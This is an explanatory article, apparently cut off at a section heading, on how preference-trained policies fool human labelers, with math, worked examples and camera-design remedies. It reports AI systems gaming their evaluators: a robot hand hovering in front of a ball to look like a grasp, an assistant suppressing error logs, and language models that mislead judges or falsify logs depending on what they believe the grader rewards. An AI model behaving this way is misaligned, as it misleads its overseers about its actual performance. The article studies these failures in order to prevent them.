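# How policies trained on short video comparisons fool human labelers, and how to design the feedback to prevent it

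## Training from clip comparisons, and the robot hand that only seemed to grasp

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, on people's judgments of its behavior. A person watches two short video clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns from hundreds or thousands of these choices to predict which behavior people prefer, and the agent then trains on the network's predictions instead of a score an engineer wrote by hand. A known weakness of the method is that the person sees only what the clip contains, often a second or two from a single camera, so an agent can win the comparison by looking successful without succeeding. In the best-known case, from 2017, a robot hand moved between the camera and the object it should have picked up, so it appeared to be holding the object.

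In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, such as measurements from a robot's body or the pixels of a game screen, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, here a neural network, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. A programmer usually writes the function that computes the reward, which is simple enough when a game keeps score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of jobs for which it is unclear how to compute the right reward from a robot's sensors. If the programmer uses a crude approximation instead, the policy often earns a high reward without doing the job. Demonstrations can sometimes replace the reward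 function, but it is hard for a person to demonstrate how a body with many joints and a nonhuman shape should move. Even then, the person can often recognize the right behavior when they see it.

Modern systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to watch and reward directly. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, therefore placed a second neural network, the reward model, between the human labeler and the policy. The reward model learns from the labeler's choices and then supplies a reward for every step of the agent's experience, including the great majority that no one looks at.

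### How the loop runs

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in its environment, the reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the sum of those scores. In the second, software cuts short clips from the recorded behavior and sends them in pairs to a labeler, who can answer that the left clip is better, the right clip is better, the two tie, or it is impossible to tell. The clips last one to two seconds, a length chosen to make good use of the labelers' time. In the third, ordinary supervised learning refits the reward model to the answers, and the refitted model is then used to score the policy.

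The clips change as training goes on. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy with random weights. The rest came during training, at a rate that fell as the agent gathered experience, so labelers mostly judged behavior that earlier answers had already shaped. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the same work, presents this ongoing feedback as a safety feature, since a person who keeps watching can spot unwanted behavior and correct it. This works only for behavior the person can see in the clip.

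The labeler's answers train a reward model, and the policy receives only that model's score for each step. If the labeler misreads a clip, no later stage of the loop checks the answer against what happened in the simulator.

### From choices to a reward function

To learn from choices, the reward model needs a rule that connects rewards with preferences. Write σ¹ and σ² for two clips, each a sequence of observations *o* and actions *a*, and r̂ for the reward that the model assigns to one step. Christiano and colleagues assume that the labeler prefers σ¹ with probability

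$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings use a similar idea, estimating the chance that one player beats another from the gap between their Elo points. Here the gap between the two clips' summed rewards gives the chance that a labeler picks one over the other. Since only the gap matters, adding the same amount to every step's reward would not change the predictions for clips of equal length. The labelers' choices therefore don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so the authors shift and rescale them to a fixed average and spread before the policy trains on them.

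Fitting the model means choosing r̂ so that the answers on record become as probable as possible. Formally, the training procedure minimizes the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big( \mu(1) \log q + \mu(2) \log (1 - q) \big)$$

where *q* is the predicted chance, from the formula above, that the labeler prefers σ¹, and μ encodes the answer. If the labeler chose σ¹, then μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0; for σ² the values change places; a tie puts one half on each. Pairs that the labeler could not judge stay out of the data.

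Suppose two clips have 20 steps each. The reward model gives the steps of σ¹ an average reward of 0.10, for a sum of 2, and the steps of σ² an average of 0.05, for a sum of 1. The predicted chance that the labeler prefers σ¹ is e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / 10.11, which is about 73 percent. If the labeler chooses σ¹, this pair adds −log 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss. If the labeler chooses σ², the pair adds −log 0.27, about 1.31, and the next round of fitting will push the reward for σ² up and the reward for σ¹ down. If the two sums eventually swapped, the loss on the pair would drop to 0.31.

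Neither formula has a term for whether the robot did its job. The only evidence in them is μ, the labeler's answer, and a mistaken answer affects the rewards as much as a correct one.

Christiano and colleagues allow for some labeling mistakes by assuming a 10 percent chance that the labeler answers at random, reasoning that people slip at some constant rate however obvious the choice. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 73 to 71 percent, and it keeps any prediction from rising above 95 percent. The allowance suits slips that fall evenly on both clips. But if a camera angle misleads the labeler in the same direction every time, the fitting procedure treats the resulting answers as a preference. Christiano and colleagues also usually average three reward models trained on different resamples of the data, but this does not help because all three learn from the same labelers.

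### How much feedback the experiments used

The researchers tested the method on eight robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and on seven Atari games. Each had a known reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure the results. They then taught three behaviors for which the benchmarks had no reward function.

| Task | Human comparisons | Labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors; an author for two tasks |
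| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors |
| Backflips by Hopper, a simulated robot | about 900, in under an hour | Authors |
| Running on one leg (the Half-Cheetah robot) | 800, in under an hour | Authors |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | Authors |

Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average comparison, so a task required between half an hour and five hours of human time. The labeling page showed two 1.5-second clips side by side, so contractors had time to watch each pair two or three times.

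OpenAI reports that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. The labelers compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which is 45 minutes of video, so they saw roughly one percent of what the robot did, and the reward model scored the rest.

The results were good on the robots and uneven on the Atari games. With 700 labels, the robot policies came close to policies trained on the true reward, and human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as labels computed from that reward. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as computed ones or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. The paper's tentative explanation is that short clips of the game are hard to follow. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

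In the robot tasks that produced the good scores, labelers could also see nearly everything that counted. The standard versions of these tasks subtract reward for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a labeler cannot see torque in a video. The remaining reward depended mostly on movement to the right, height and posture, all of which are visible on a screen.

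### The robot hand

Grasping is harder to judge from video because success depends on contact between two objects in depth. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray describe a failure of this kind in *Learning from human preferences*, the OpenAI blog post that announced the work on June 13, 2017. They warn that the algorithm performs only as well as the labeler's intuition about correct behavior, and that in some domains the agent may adopt a policy that tricks the labeler. In their example, which the post shows in an animation, a robot that was supposed to grasp items put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". They write that they solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped labelers estimate depth.

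A hand that has closed around a ball and a hand floating some way in front of it can look much the same from one fixed viewpoint. OpenAI published no training history, but the training loop suggests a plausible way the policy learned to hover there. An untrained hand moves at random and sometimes passes in front of the ball. A labeler asked which of two clips is closer to a grasp will tend to pick that one over a clip of the hand waving in empty space. The reward model then scores that position higher, and the policy returns to it more often until the behavior becomes established, without learning to grasp anything.

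None of this requires a plan to mislead or any knowledge that a labeler exists. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They chose this wording so that a system could qualify without having beliefs or goals of its own. They count the hand as an example and note that the deception arose without any awareness of the evaluator. "Trick" is therefore a fair word for what the policy did, as long as it describes the effect on the labeler and implies no motive.

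The robot hand case is thinly documented. The 2017 paper contains no grasping task, in the main text or the appendices. Its robots hop, walk, swim, run and balance poles. The closest task is Reacher, in which an arm should bring a green dot close to a red one. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of comparisons used for the hand, how often labelers preferred a false grasp, or whether the behavior appeared in more than one training run. It also gives no success rate from before or after the white lines were added, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The phrase "in some domains" may refer to other cases, but the post describes only this one. DeepMind's post from the day before does not mention the hand. *Gathering human feedback*, which OpenAI published when it later released code for the method, lists a reward predictor, an example agent and a web page for labelers as the main parts,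 and does not mention a grasping task.

The researchers saw a policy fool a labeler and published the footage, which shows that this can happen. We can't estimate from the footage how often it happens or how well depth cues prevent it.

Later accounts make the example seem better documented than it is. In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post about behavior that satisfies the letter of an objective but not its purpose, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that fooled the evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object. They credit the animation to the 2017 paper, but it does not appear there. Park and colleagues cite the same paper and add that the hand had never touched the ball. That may well be true, but it is not in OpenAI's post.

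The most recent account, in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is more careful about the source. *AI Finds A Way* collects 26 cases in which learning systems surprised their makers. Its heading for this story cites both the 2017 paper and OpenAI's blog post, but its list of sources gives only the blog post for the hand. Dharna and colleagues obtained new material from the researchers involved in 16 of the cases, but not this one, so nine years after the event the public evidence is still a few sentences and an animation. They blame the single viewpoint, which fits OpenAI's choice of repair. They also write that a person judged from the screen whether the robot was holding the object, whereas OpenAI describes a choice between two clips. The difference matters because a labeler asked whether the hand holds the ball can answer no to every clip, while one comparing two failures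 will often find that one looks better, and the reward model learns from that answer too.

### Wrong labels and wrong generalization

A reward model can learn to reward failure in two ways, and the remedy depends on which one occurred. The labeler may approve a failure, as with the robot hand, and the model may accurately learn that approval. Or the labels may be correct, but the model may generalize poorly from them to behavior that was never labeled. Krakovna and colleagues separate the two, using the hand as an example of inaccurate human feedback and naming poor generalization as another way a learned reward can go wrong.

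The 2017 work also includes an example of bad generalization. Leike and colleagues explain that when feedback stopped early in training, the policy kept exploring and reached situations for which the reward model had no labels. The model sometimes predicted too much reward there, and the policy pursued it. In the Atari game Pong, the agent ended up hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning or losing points. Christiano and colleagues report the same endless rallies in an experiment where they gathered all comparisons at the start. The labels in that experiment came from a program that used the game's true reward, so the policy went wrong even though no human was judging the clips.

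More comparisons can fix the Pong failure. A labeler who sees an endless rally beside a clip in which the agent scores will choose the clip with the score, which gives the reward model the information it lacked. More comparisons make the robot hand failure worse, because labelers are likely to misread new clips from the same camera position in the same way, giving the reward model more evidence for a false conclusion. When a policy gets high predicted reward for failed attempts, more labels should help if labelers would reject those attempts on seeing them, but if they would approve them, the view has to change first.

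The labeler and the reward model can also receive different information. In the Atari experiments they received nearly the same information, since the model's input was the game screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked four frames deep. On the simulated robots, the labeler watched a video, while the reward model, a small network with two layers of 64 units, took the policy's actions and the simulator's observations, which are lists of measurements. OpenAI's post ends with a short hand-written reward function for a backflip, included for comparison with the learned reward, which takes the robot's height directly from the first entry in such a list.

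In a grasping task built along those lines, with the positions of hand and object among the observations, the reward model would have the information it needs to distinguish a grip from a hover. It would still learn to reward the hover because the labels do, and exact positions could let it learn precisely which region in front of the object wins approval from that camera. With better labels, it could use the same positions to learn the difference. A reward model that received only the labeler's own picture could not reliably separate two cases that look alike in it, even if someone with a better view supplied perfect labels. OpenAI has not published what the hand's reward model received, so it is impossible to say which of these situations the white lines had to fix.

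## Why training on a labeler's approval favors the appearance of success

The robot hand won comparisons because labelers judged it from a picture that left out depth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such failures mathematically. It analyzes what a policy learns under partial observability, where the judge sees only part of what determines whether the task was done. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for preference-based training of language models, but the mathematics applies equally to a robot on video.

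### True return and apparent return

Let *s* stand for everything that happened in an episode, on camera or off. Its true return, G(*s*), is the total reward the behavior deserves. The labeler sees only an observation O(*s*), such as a video, and forms a belief B about which episodes could have produced it. The apparent return is the average true return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

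Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. A hand that hovers in front of the ball has a true return of 0. If the labeler believes with probability 0.8 that the hand is holding the ball, the apparent return is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8. The labeler has the right goal, so the gap comes entirely from a mistaken belief about what happened.

When the labeler compares two episodes, the model gives the probability of each choice as

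$$P(s^1 \succ s^2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G_{\text{obs}}(s^1) - G_{\text{obs}}(s^2))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is again the Bradley-Terry model, but with apparent returns in place of true ones. The number β sets how reliably the labeler picks the episode that looks better, from about half the time when β is near zero to almost always when it is high. Real people are less consistent than the model assumes. Lang and colleagues consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as the ones they derive.

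### Why standard training maximizes the apparent return

Standard training fits the reward model as though the labeler had seen everything. With enough comparisons, the choice frequencies reveal the probabilities P, and inverting the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(s^1 \succ s^2)}{P(s^2 \succ s^1)} = G_{\text{obs}}(s^1) - G_{\text{obs}}(s^2)$$

The best-fitting return function therefore reproduces the differences in apparent return between episodes, so it equals apparent return plus a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest expected apparent return, J_obs, while the designer wanted the highest expected true return, J. Collecting more labels from the same view doesn't remove this mismatch, because the derivation already assumes unlimited labels.

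The derivation requires that the same events always produce the same observation, as they do with a fixed camera in a simulator. It also requires that the learned return can take any value for any episode. The reward models of Christiano and colleagues instead add up a reward for each step, so they may only approximate G_obs.

Lang and colleagues prove that the gap between J_obs and J would vanish if the labeler knew exactly which policy had produced the video, knew how the environment worked and reasoned perfectly about both. They call this case unrealistic, but it helps show where the error comes from. A belief of 0.8 that the hand is holding the ball might be reasonable at first, if eight of every ten hands in that position really were holding it. Once the policy starts hovering, almost none of them are. The video looks the same, so a labeler who doesn't know that the policy has changed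 keeps the old belief.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. Its simulated experiments also showed that labelers often do harm by assuming that the agent acts optimally. These beliefs are about what an agent can do, whereas B is about what happened in a particular video, but someone who expects a robot to be competent is presumably more likely to believe that a video shows a grasp.

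### A worked grasping example

Suppose one policy makes real attempts to pick up the ball and succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the camera shows clearly whether each attempt worked. Its true and apparent expected returns are both 0.6. A second policy always hovers, so its true return is 0, but its apparent return is 0.8. Training on the labelers' choices favors the second policy because its apparent return is higher.

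Training favors the hover even though labelers prefer a real grasp when they see one. With β = 5, a labeler comparing a visible successful grasp with the hover picks the grasp with probability σ(5 × 0.2), or 73 percent. Against a visible failure, the same labeler picks the hover 98 percent of the time. The hover only has to score higher than what the policy can otherwise achieve on average, and that average includes the 40 percent of real attempts that visibly fail.

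The threshold in this example is a belief of 0.6, the success rate of the real attempts. If the policy could already grasp 90 percent of the time, a hover that convinces labelers with probability 0.8 would lose to a real attempt. Early in training, when perhaps one attempt in twenty works, a belief of just over 0.05 is enough for the hover to win. Hovering therefore has the largest advantage while the policy is least skilled, and a policy that settles on it gets little further practice at grasping.

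Counting which behavior wins more comparisons can miss the problem, because the count ignores how large each preference is. If the labeler's belief drops to 0.65 and β stays at 5, the labeler prefers a randomly chosen real attempt to the hover 53 percent of the time, yet training still favors the hover because 0.65 is more than 0.6. The reward model recovers the size of each preference from the choice frequencies, and the policy trains on that.

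### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the labeler's mistake about an episode with two quantities, only one of which can be above zero for a given episode:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

The first is the overestimation error and the second is the underestimation error. Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are their averages over the episodes a policy produces.

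A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its expected apparent return are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its expected true return are both lower, which means it gives up real performance to keep the labeler from underestimating it. The paper's example is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting describing last week's work to an advisor in detail. This leaves the advisor better informed but the student worse off, because a fifteen-minute summary would have left time to plan what comes next.

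Training on a labeler's approval can also lead a robot to choose a less reliable grasp. Suppose the robot's most reliable way to grasp a ball succeeds 90 percent of the time, but its arm hides the grasp from the camera, so the labeler always puts the chance of success at 50 percent. Another grasp, which holds the ball up to the camera, succeeds only 70 percent of the time, but the labeler can see the result. The first grasp has an apparent return of 0.5 and the second has 0.7, so training picks the second.

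| Policy | True return J | Apparent return J_obs | Overestimation Ē⁺ | Underestimation Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempts in clear view | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Hovering in front of the ball | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Reliable grasp behind the arm | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Showy grasp held up to the camera | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Relative to real attempts in clear view, hovering is deceptive inflation. Relative to the reliable grasp, the showy grasp is overjustification.

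The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, connects these definitions to training. It covers the case where observations are deterministic, one policy maximizes true return, another maximizes apparent return, and neither maximizes both. The second policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first.

The proof is short. In every episode, overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent return minus true return, so on average

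$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Write π* for the truly best policy and π_obs for the apparently best one. By assumption π_obs has the higher apparent return and the lower true return, so the right-hand side is larger for π_obs than for π*. The left-hand side must be larger too, which rearranges to

$$\big(\bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)\big) + \big(\bar{E}^-(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big) > 0$$

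At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, overestimation and apparent return both rose, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, underestimation and true return both fell, which is overjustification.

The theorem classifies the failures but doesn't predict how often they occur or how severe they are. If the camera shows everything that matters, apparent and true return agree, and no policy meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem is useful in practice because it identifies two different faults. Someone who checks only for false successes would catch the hovering hand but miss the robot that abandoned its best grasp because labelers couldn't see it.

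Lang and colleagues demonstrate both faults in small simulations of a software assistant whose labeler reads only a log. In one, the assistant installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. It can add a command that suppresses error messages. A labeler who sees nothing in the log about CUDA can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the drivers or failed and hid the failure. With the rewards used in the experiments, training favors the suppression command over an open attempt unless the labeler is more than five-sixths sure of a hidden failure, and at even odds it does so by a comfortable margin.

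Extreme suspicion causes the opposite problem. When only one CUDA installation in ten succeeds, it is best to stop after installing the drivers. But a labeler who is 90 percent sure that missing output means a hidden failure penalizes stopping. The trained assistant therefore attempts the installation in full view to avoid suspicion, even though this lowers the true return.

### What short clips add

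In this model the labeler compares whole episodes, but the labelers in the 2017 experiments saw clips of only a second or two. A clip that ends as the fingers close does not show whether the ball later falls. More episodes are therefore consistent with a short clip than with a longer video from the same camera, and the belief B has to cover what happened before and after the clip as well as what the camera angle hid.

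*RLHS* (2025) separates two problems that short clips combine. One is partial observability, which Lang and colleagues study. The other is misprediction, in which a person wrongly forecasts consequences that come after the interaction they are judging. In a grasping clip, a hidden gap between hand and ball is a case of partial observability. A later drop resembles misprediction, although *RLHS* concerns people who use AI systems and how their decisions turn out later. Another camera could reveal the gap but not a drop that happens after the clip ends.

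Training on clips also changes the comparison, because the policy collects reward for every clip instead of once per episode. Suppose an episode lasts ten clips, the reward model gives each clip its apparent return, and approaching the ball earns nothing. A hovering hand reaches its position after one clip and stays there for nine, collecting 9 × 0.8, or 7.2. A real attempt takes five clips to reach the ball, then succeeds 60 percent of the time and holds it for the other five, for an average of 3. Hovering now earns more whenever the labeler's belief in the false success exceeds one third, compared with 0.6 when reward is given once per episode. These numbers are invented, but whenever a false success is quicker to reach or easier to hold than a real one, summing rewards over time adds to its advantage.

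The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because a per-step reward fitted to clips may not match the apparent return of a whole episode. The basic problem remains, since the labeler's choices still depend on what the labeler believes about each clip.

### Repairing the reward by modeling the labeler's belief

If a designer knew what labelers believed on seeing each clip, they could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward model. In the grasping example, the labelers' choices imply that the hovering picture is worth 0.8 and a visible grasp is worth 1. If labelers assign probability 0.8 to the picture showing a grasp, the value *h* of hovering satisfies 0.8 × 1 + 0.2*h* = 0.8, which gives the correct value of 0. The reward model can apply that value only if its own input distinguishes a hover from a grasp.

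Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of their software tasks. In the second task, the assistant installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for it. A successful NumPy installation produces no message unless the assistant turns on verbose logging, and the labeler dislikes reading verbose logs.

| Situation | Standard training chose | Training with the belief modeled chose | Was the second choice the best policy? |
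|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA succeeds half the time; labeler gives even odds that silence hides a failure | Installing with errors suppressed | Installing with errors suppressed | No |
| CUDA succeeds one time in ten; labeler is 90% sure that silence hides a failure | Installing openly | Stopping after the drivers | Yes |
| NumPy succeeds half the time; labeler is 90% sure that silence means success | Skipping NumPy | Installing with normal logging | Yes |
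| NumPy succeeds half the time; labeler is 10% sure that silence means success | Installing with verbose logging | Installing with normal logging | Yes |

Standard training failed in all four cases, and the repair fixed three. The paper attributes the success in the second row to luck, because its theory predicts that the labels there don't determine the right answer. The conditions were also very favorable, since the labeler was a program with known beliefs, the reward model trained on the labeler's exact choice probabilities, and the environments had only a handful of states.

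More labels can't fix the failure in the first row, because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The labeler's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the labeler thinks each one is. If a reward function greatly overvalues success with suppression, and undervalues success without it by enough to keep that average the same, it still fits every choice perfectly, but a policy trained on it suppresses errors.

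In general, a candidate return function fits the labeler's choices exactly when it equals G + G′ + *c*. Here *c* is a constant, and G′ is a return function that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the labeler's belief for every possible observation. The repair can recover G only if zero is the only such G′. The grasping example becomes ambiguous in this way if labelers never see a grasp clearly. The equation is then 0.8*g* + 0.2*h* = 0.8, where the value *g* of grasping and the value *h* of hovering are both unknown. Setting *g* to 1 and *h* to 0 solves it, but so does setting *g* to 0 and *h* to 4, which would train the robot to hover on purpose. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the functions that fit the labels lead to worse policies than ignoring the labeler's blind spot does.

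The designer's estimate of the belief will also be somewhat wrong. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the estimate provably cause only small errors in the inferred returns. In the grasping example with clear views of real grasps, the repair works even with quite large errors, because any estimate above 0.5 gives hovering a value below 0.6, so real attempts score higher.

Having labelers answer differently, for instance by distrusting any picture that might show a hover, doesn't always solve the problem. The paper's appendix contains an example in which no pattern of answers works. It is structured like a grasping task where a real grasp and a hover look identical. Suppose labelers' choices give that picture a value of *v*, with visible failure worth 0. Hovering earns *v* every time and real attempts earn it 60 percent of the time, so hovering scores higher for any positive *v*. If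 *v* is negative, the best policy is to fail visibly. Instructions to labelers can't fix that setup, though a better view could.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the robot hand to explain the repair. If the designer knows that the labeler believed the ball was in the hand, the approval can count toward grasping instead of hovering. They consider it unrealistic that people form probabilities over entire sequences of states, so they describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. The ambiguity disappears if the labeler's beliefs across all the observations span, in the linear algebra sense, every combination of features that can occur. Each kind of clip supplies one equation, as above, and the designer needs enough different equations to solve for the unknowns.

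But the designer can't list the features a labeler uses. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the true one as long as it can represent everything the true one can, and they suggest building it from a large pretrained model. This is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper, and no one has yet shown that belief modeling works on people watching robots. Lang and colleagues also mention simpler alternatives, such as mixing a few expensive labels based on full observation with many cheap ones.

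### Measurements with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure the gap between approval and success with real people. Judges assessed text and computer programs, and a time limit restricted what they could check, as the camera does in a robot clip. For the reading task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

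The researchers compared each language model before and after RLHF. For the reading task they used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of answers to reading questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. For programming they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated judges in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

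| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Judges made more mistakes on programs from the trained model, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, correctness went up and the wrong answers misled judges far less often.

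This looks like deceptive inflation, and Lang and colleagues cite it as evidence consistent with their definition. But the reading experiments had a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story the question was about. Its input was the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. The policy received a story cut so short that about 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer.

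Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They supplied the full story to both networks, switched to a newer language model that could process longer text, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the earlier pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy disappeared. In another run with the newer model, they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern did not return. Missing information was therefore not enough by itself to reproduce the original result.

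The rerun covered one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the text limits cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. This is a milder fault, and nobody has measured its effect on the result. The original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, since real judges lack the time to check everything. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither restriction. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that deployed systems trained on user feedback have misled people. They question how often ordinary training with paid labelers produces this behavior.

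The original measurements still show that judges accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but they no longer reliably estimate how competent RLHF affects human judgment. The flawed setup is still useful to someone collecting robot clips because it resembles a bad camera angle. The reward model lacked the information it needed to reward correct answers, and the policy had little chance of producing them. In the rerun, accuracy rose once both had that information.

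### Whether to call it deception

Lang and colleagues use "deceptive" in Park and colleagues' sense, which does not require intention and so covers the hovering hand. They note that Ward and colleagues (2023) do require intention. Under that definition, a labeler's mistake is not enough to make a policy deceptive.

There is a case for using the word "deception" even without proof of intent. Training selects behavior for its apparent return, so the labelers' false belief is no accident. In the hand's case, that belief accounted for all of the apparent return. Someone who waits for proof of intent may ignore a robot that reliably fools its labelers. Another advantage is that deceptive inflation can be measured by comparing approval with outcomes, without settling what happens inside the network.

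But the formal definition includes behavior that few people would call deceptive. It requires overestimation and apparent return to rise, whatever happens to true return. Suppose a robot improves from 60 to 90 percent real success, and labelers mistake half of its remaining failures for grasps. Its apparent return rises to 0.95 and its average overestimation from 0 to 0.05, so the improved robot shows deceptive inflation relative to the old one. Designers should worry about the case in the theorem, where true return also falls. An example in the paper's appendix also shows that the policy isn't rewarded for the labeler's error itself, since maximizing apparent return can select an action that looks either better or worse than it is.

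The language-model results require the same care. Wen and colleagues call the misleading behavior "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it, which leaves open whether the model did. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. A similar probe had detected bad programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them when given a hidden cue, but theirs did little better than chance on programs from the RLHF model. The RLHF model may have had no hidden intention to detect, or the probe may just have failed to transfer to it.

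Changing what a system believes about its judge and checking whether its behavior follows would give evidence of something closer to intent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave versions of a language model opposite beliefs. One version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the organization's leadership demanded honesty, and the other believed that these roles were reversed. The researchers measured how often each version broke an explicit promise or falsified a log. A model from early in reinforcement learning behaved much the same under either belief. One from late in training was considerably more dishonest when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion, and it broke its promise only 9 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

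This test does not apply to a policy whose only inputs are the positions of a hand and a ball, because it has no beliefs about a grader that anyone could change. For such a policy, "deceptive" can describe only the effect on labelers. The distinction also affects the remedy, because this policy cannot detect a second camera that a designer adds as a check, so it should behave the same under the check as in training. A system that responds to its beliefs about the grader might behave well only when it expects the check.

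## Choosing the camera view and the depth cues

The person who sets up the scene can often keep labelers from mistaking a hover for a grasp, because camera position, lighting and added markings determine how different the two look.

### Why one picture leaves depth open

A camera maps each point in a scene to the pixel where the line from that point to the lens crosses the image. For a point X to the side of the camera's axis, Y above it and Z in front of the lens, the image coordinates are

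$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad y = f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

where *f* is the focal length, measured here in pixels. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves *x* and *y* unchanged. All points on one line of sight therefore land on the same pixel, and the pixel's position gives no distance along the line.

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 1 m from a ball. A gripper 9 cm wide would span 90 pixels at the ball's distance. If it hovers 10 cm closer to the camera on the same line of sight, it spans 100 pixels, about 11 percent more. To tell that the gripper is not at the ball, a labeler would have to notice the extra 10 pixels and know how wide the gripper should look. Even that might not be enough, because a gripper at the ball would also span 100 pixels if it were open 1 cm wider. Park and Woldstad (2001) describe the known size of an object as an often weak or ineffective cue to its distance.

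Overlap shows which object is in front but not how far apart the objects are. A hand hovering between the camera and the ball covers part of the ball, and so can a hand gripping it. If the ball covers part of a finger, the hand can't be entirely in front, but in many real grasps the ball doesn't cover any part of a finger from a given angle.

A second camera, turned by an angle θ around the ball, shows a gap *d* along the first camera's line of sight as a sideways gap of *d* sin θ. For the 10 cm hover, measured between the centers of the ball and gripper, the sideways gap is 5 cm at 30 degrees and the full 10 cm at 90 degrees. At 30 degrees, a gripper this wide would still cover the edge of the ball, so the labeler would see a badly placed gripper. At 90 degrees, the labeler would see several centimeters of background between the two.

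### Lines, shadows and extra views

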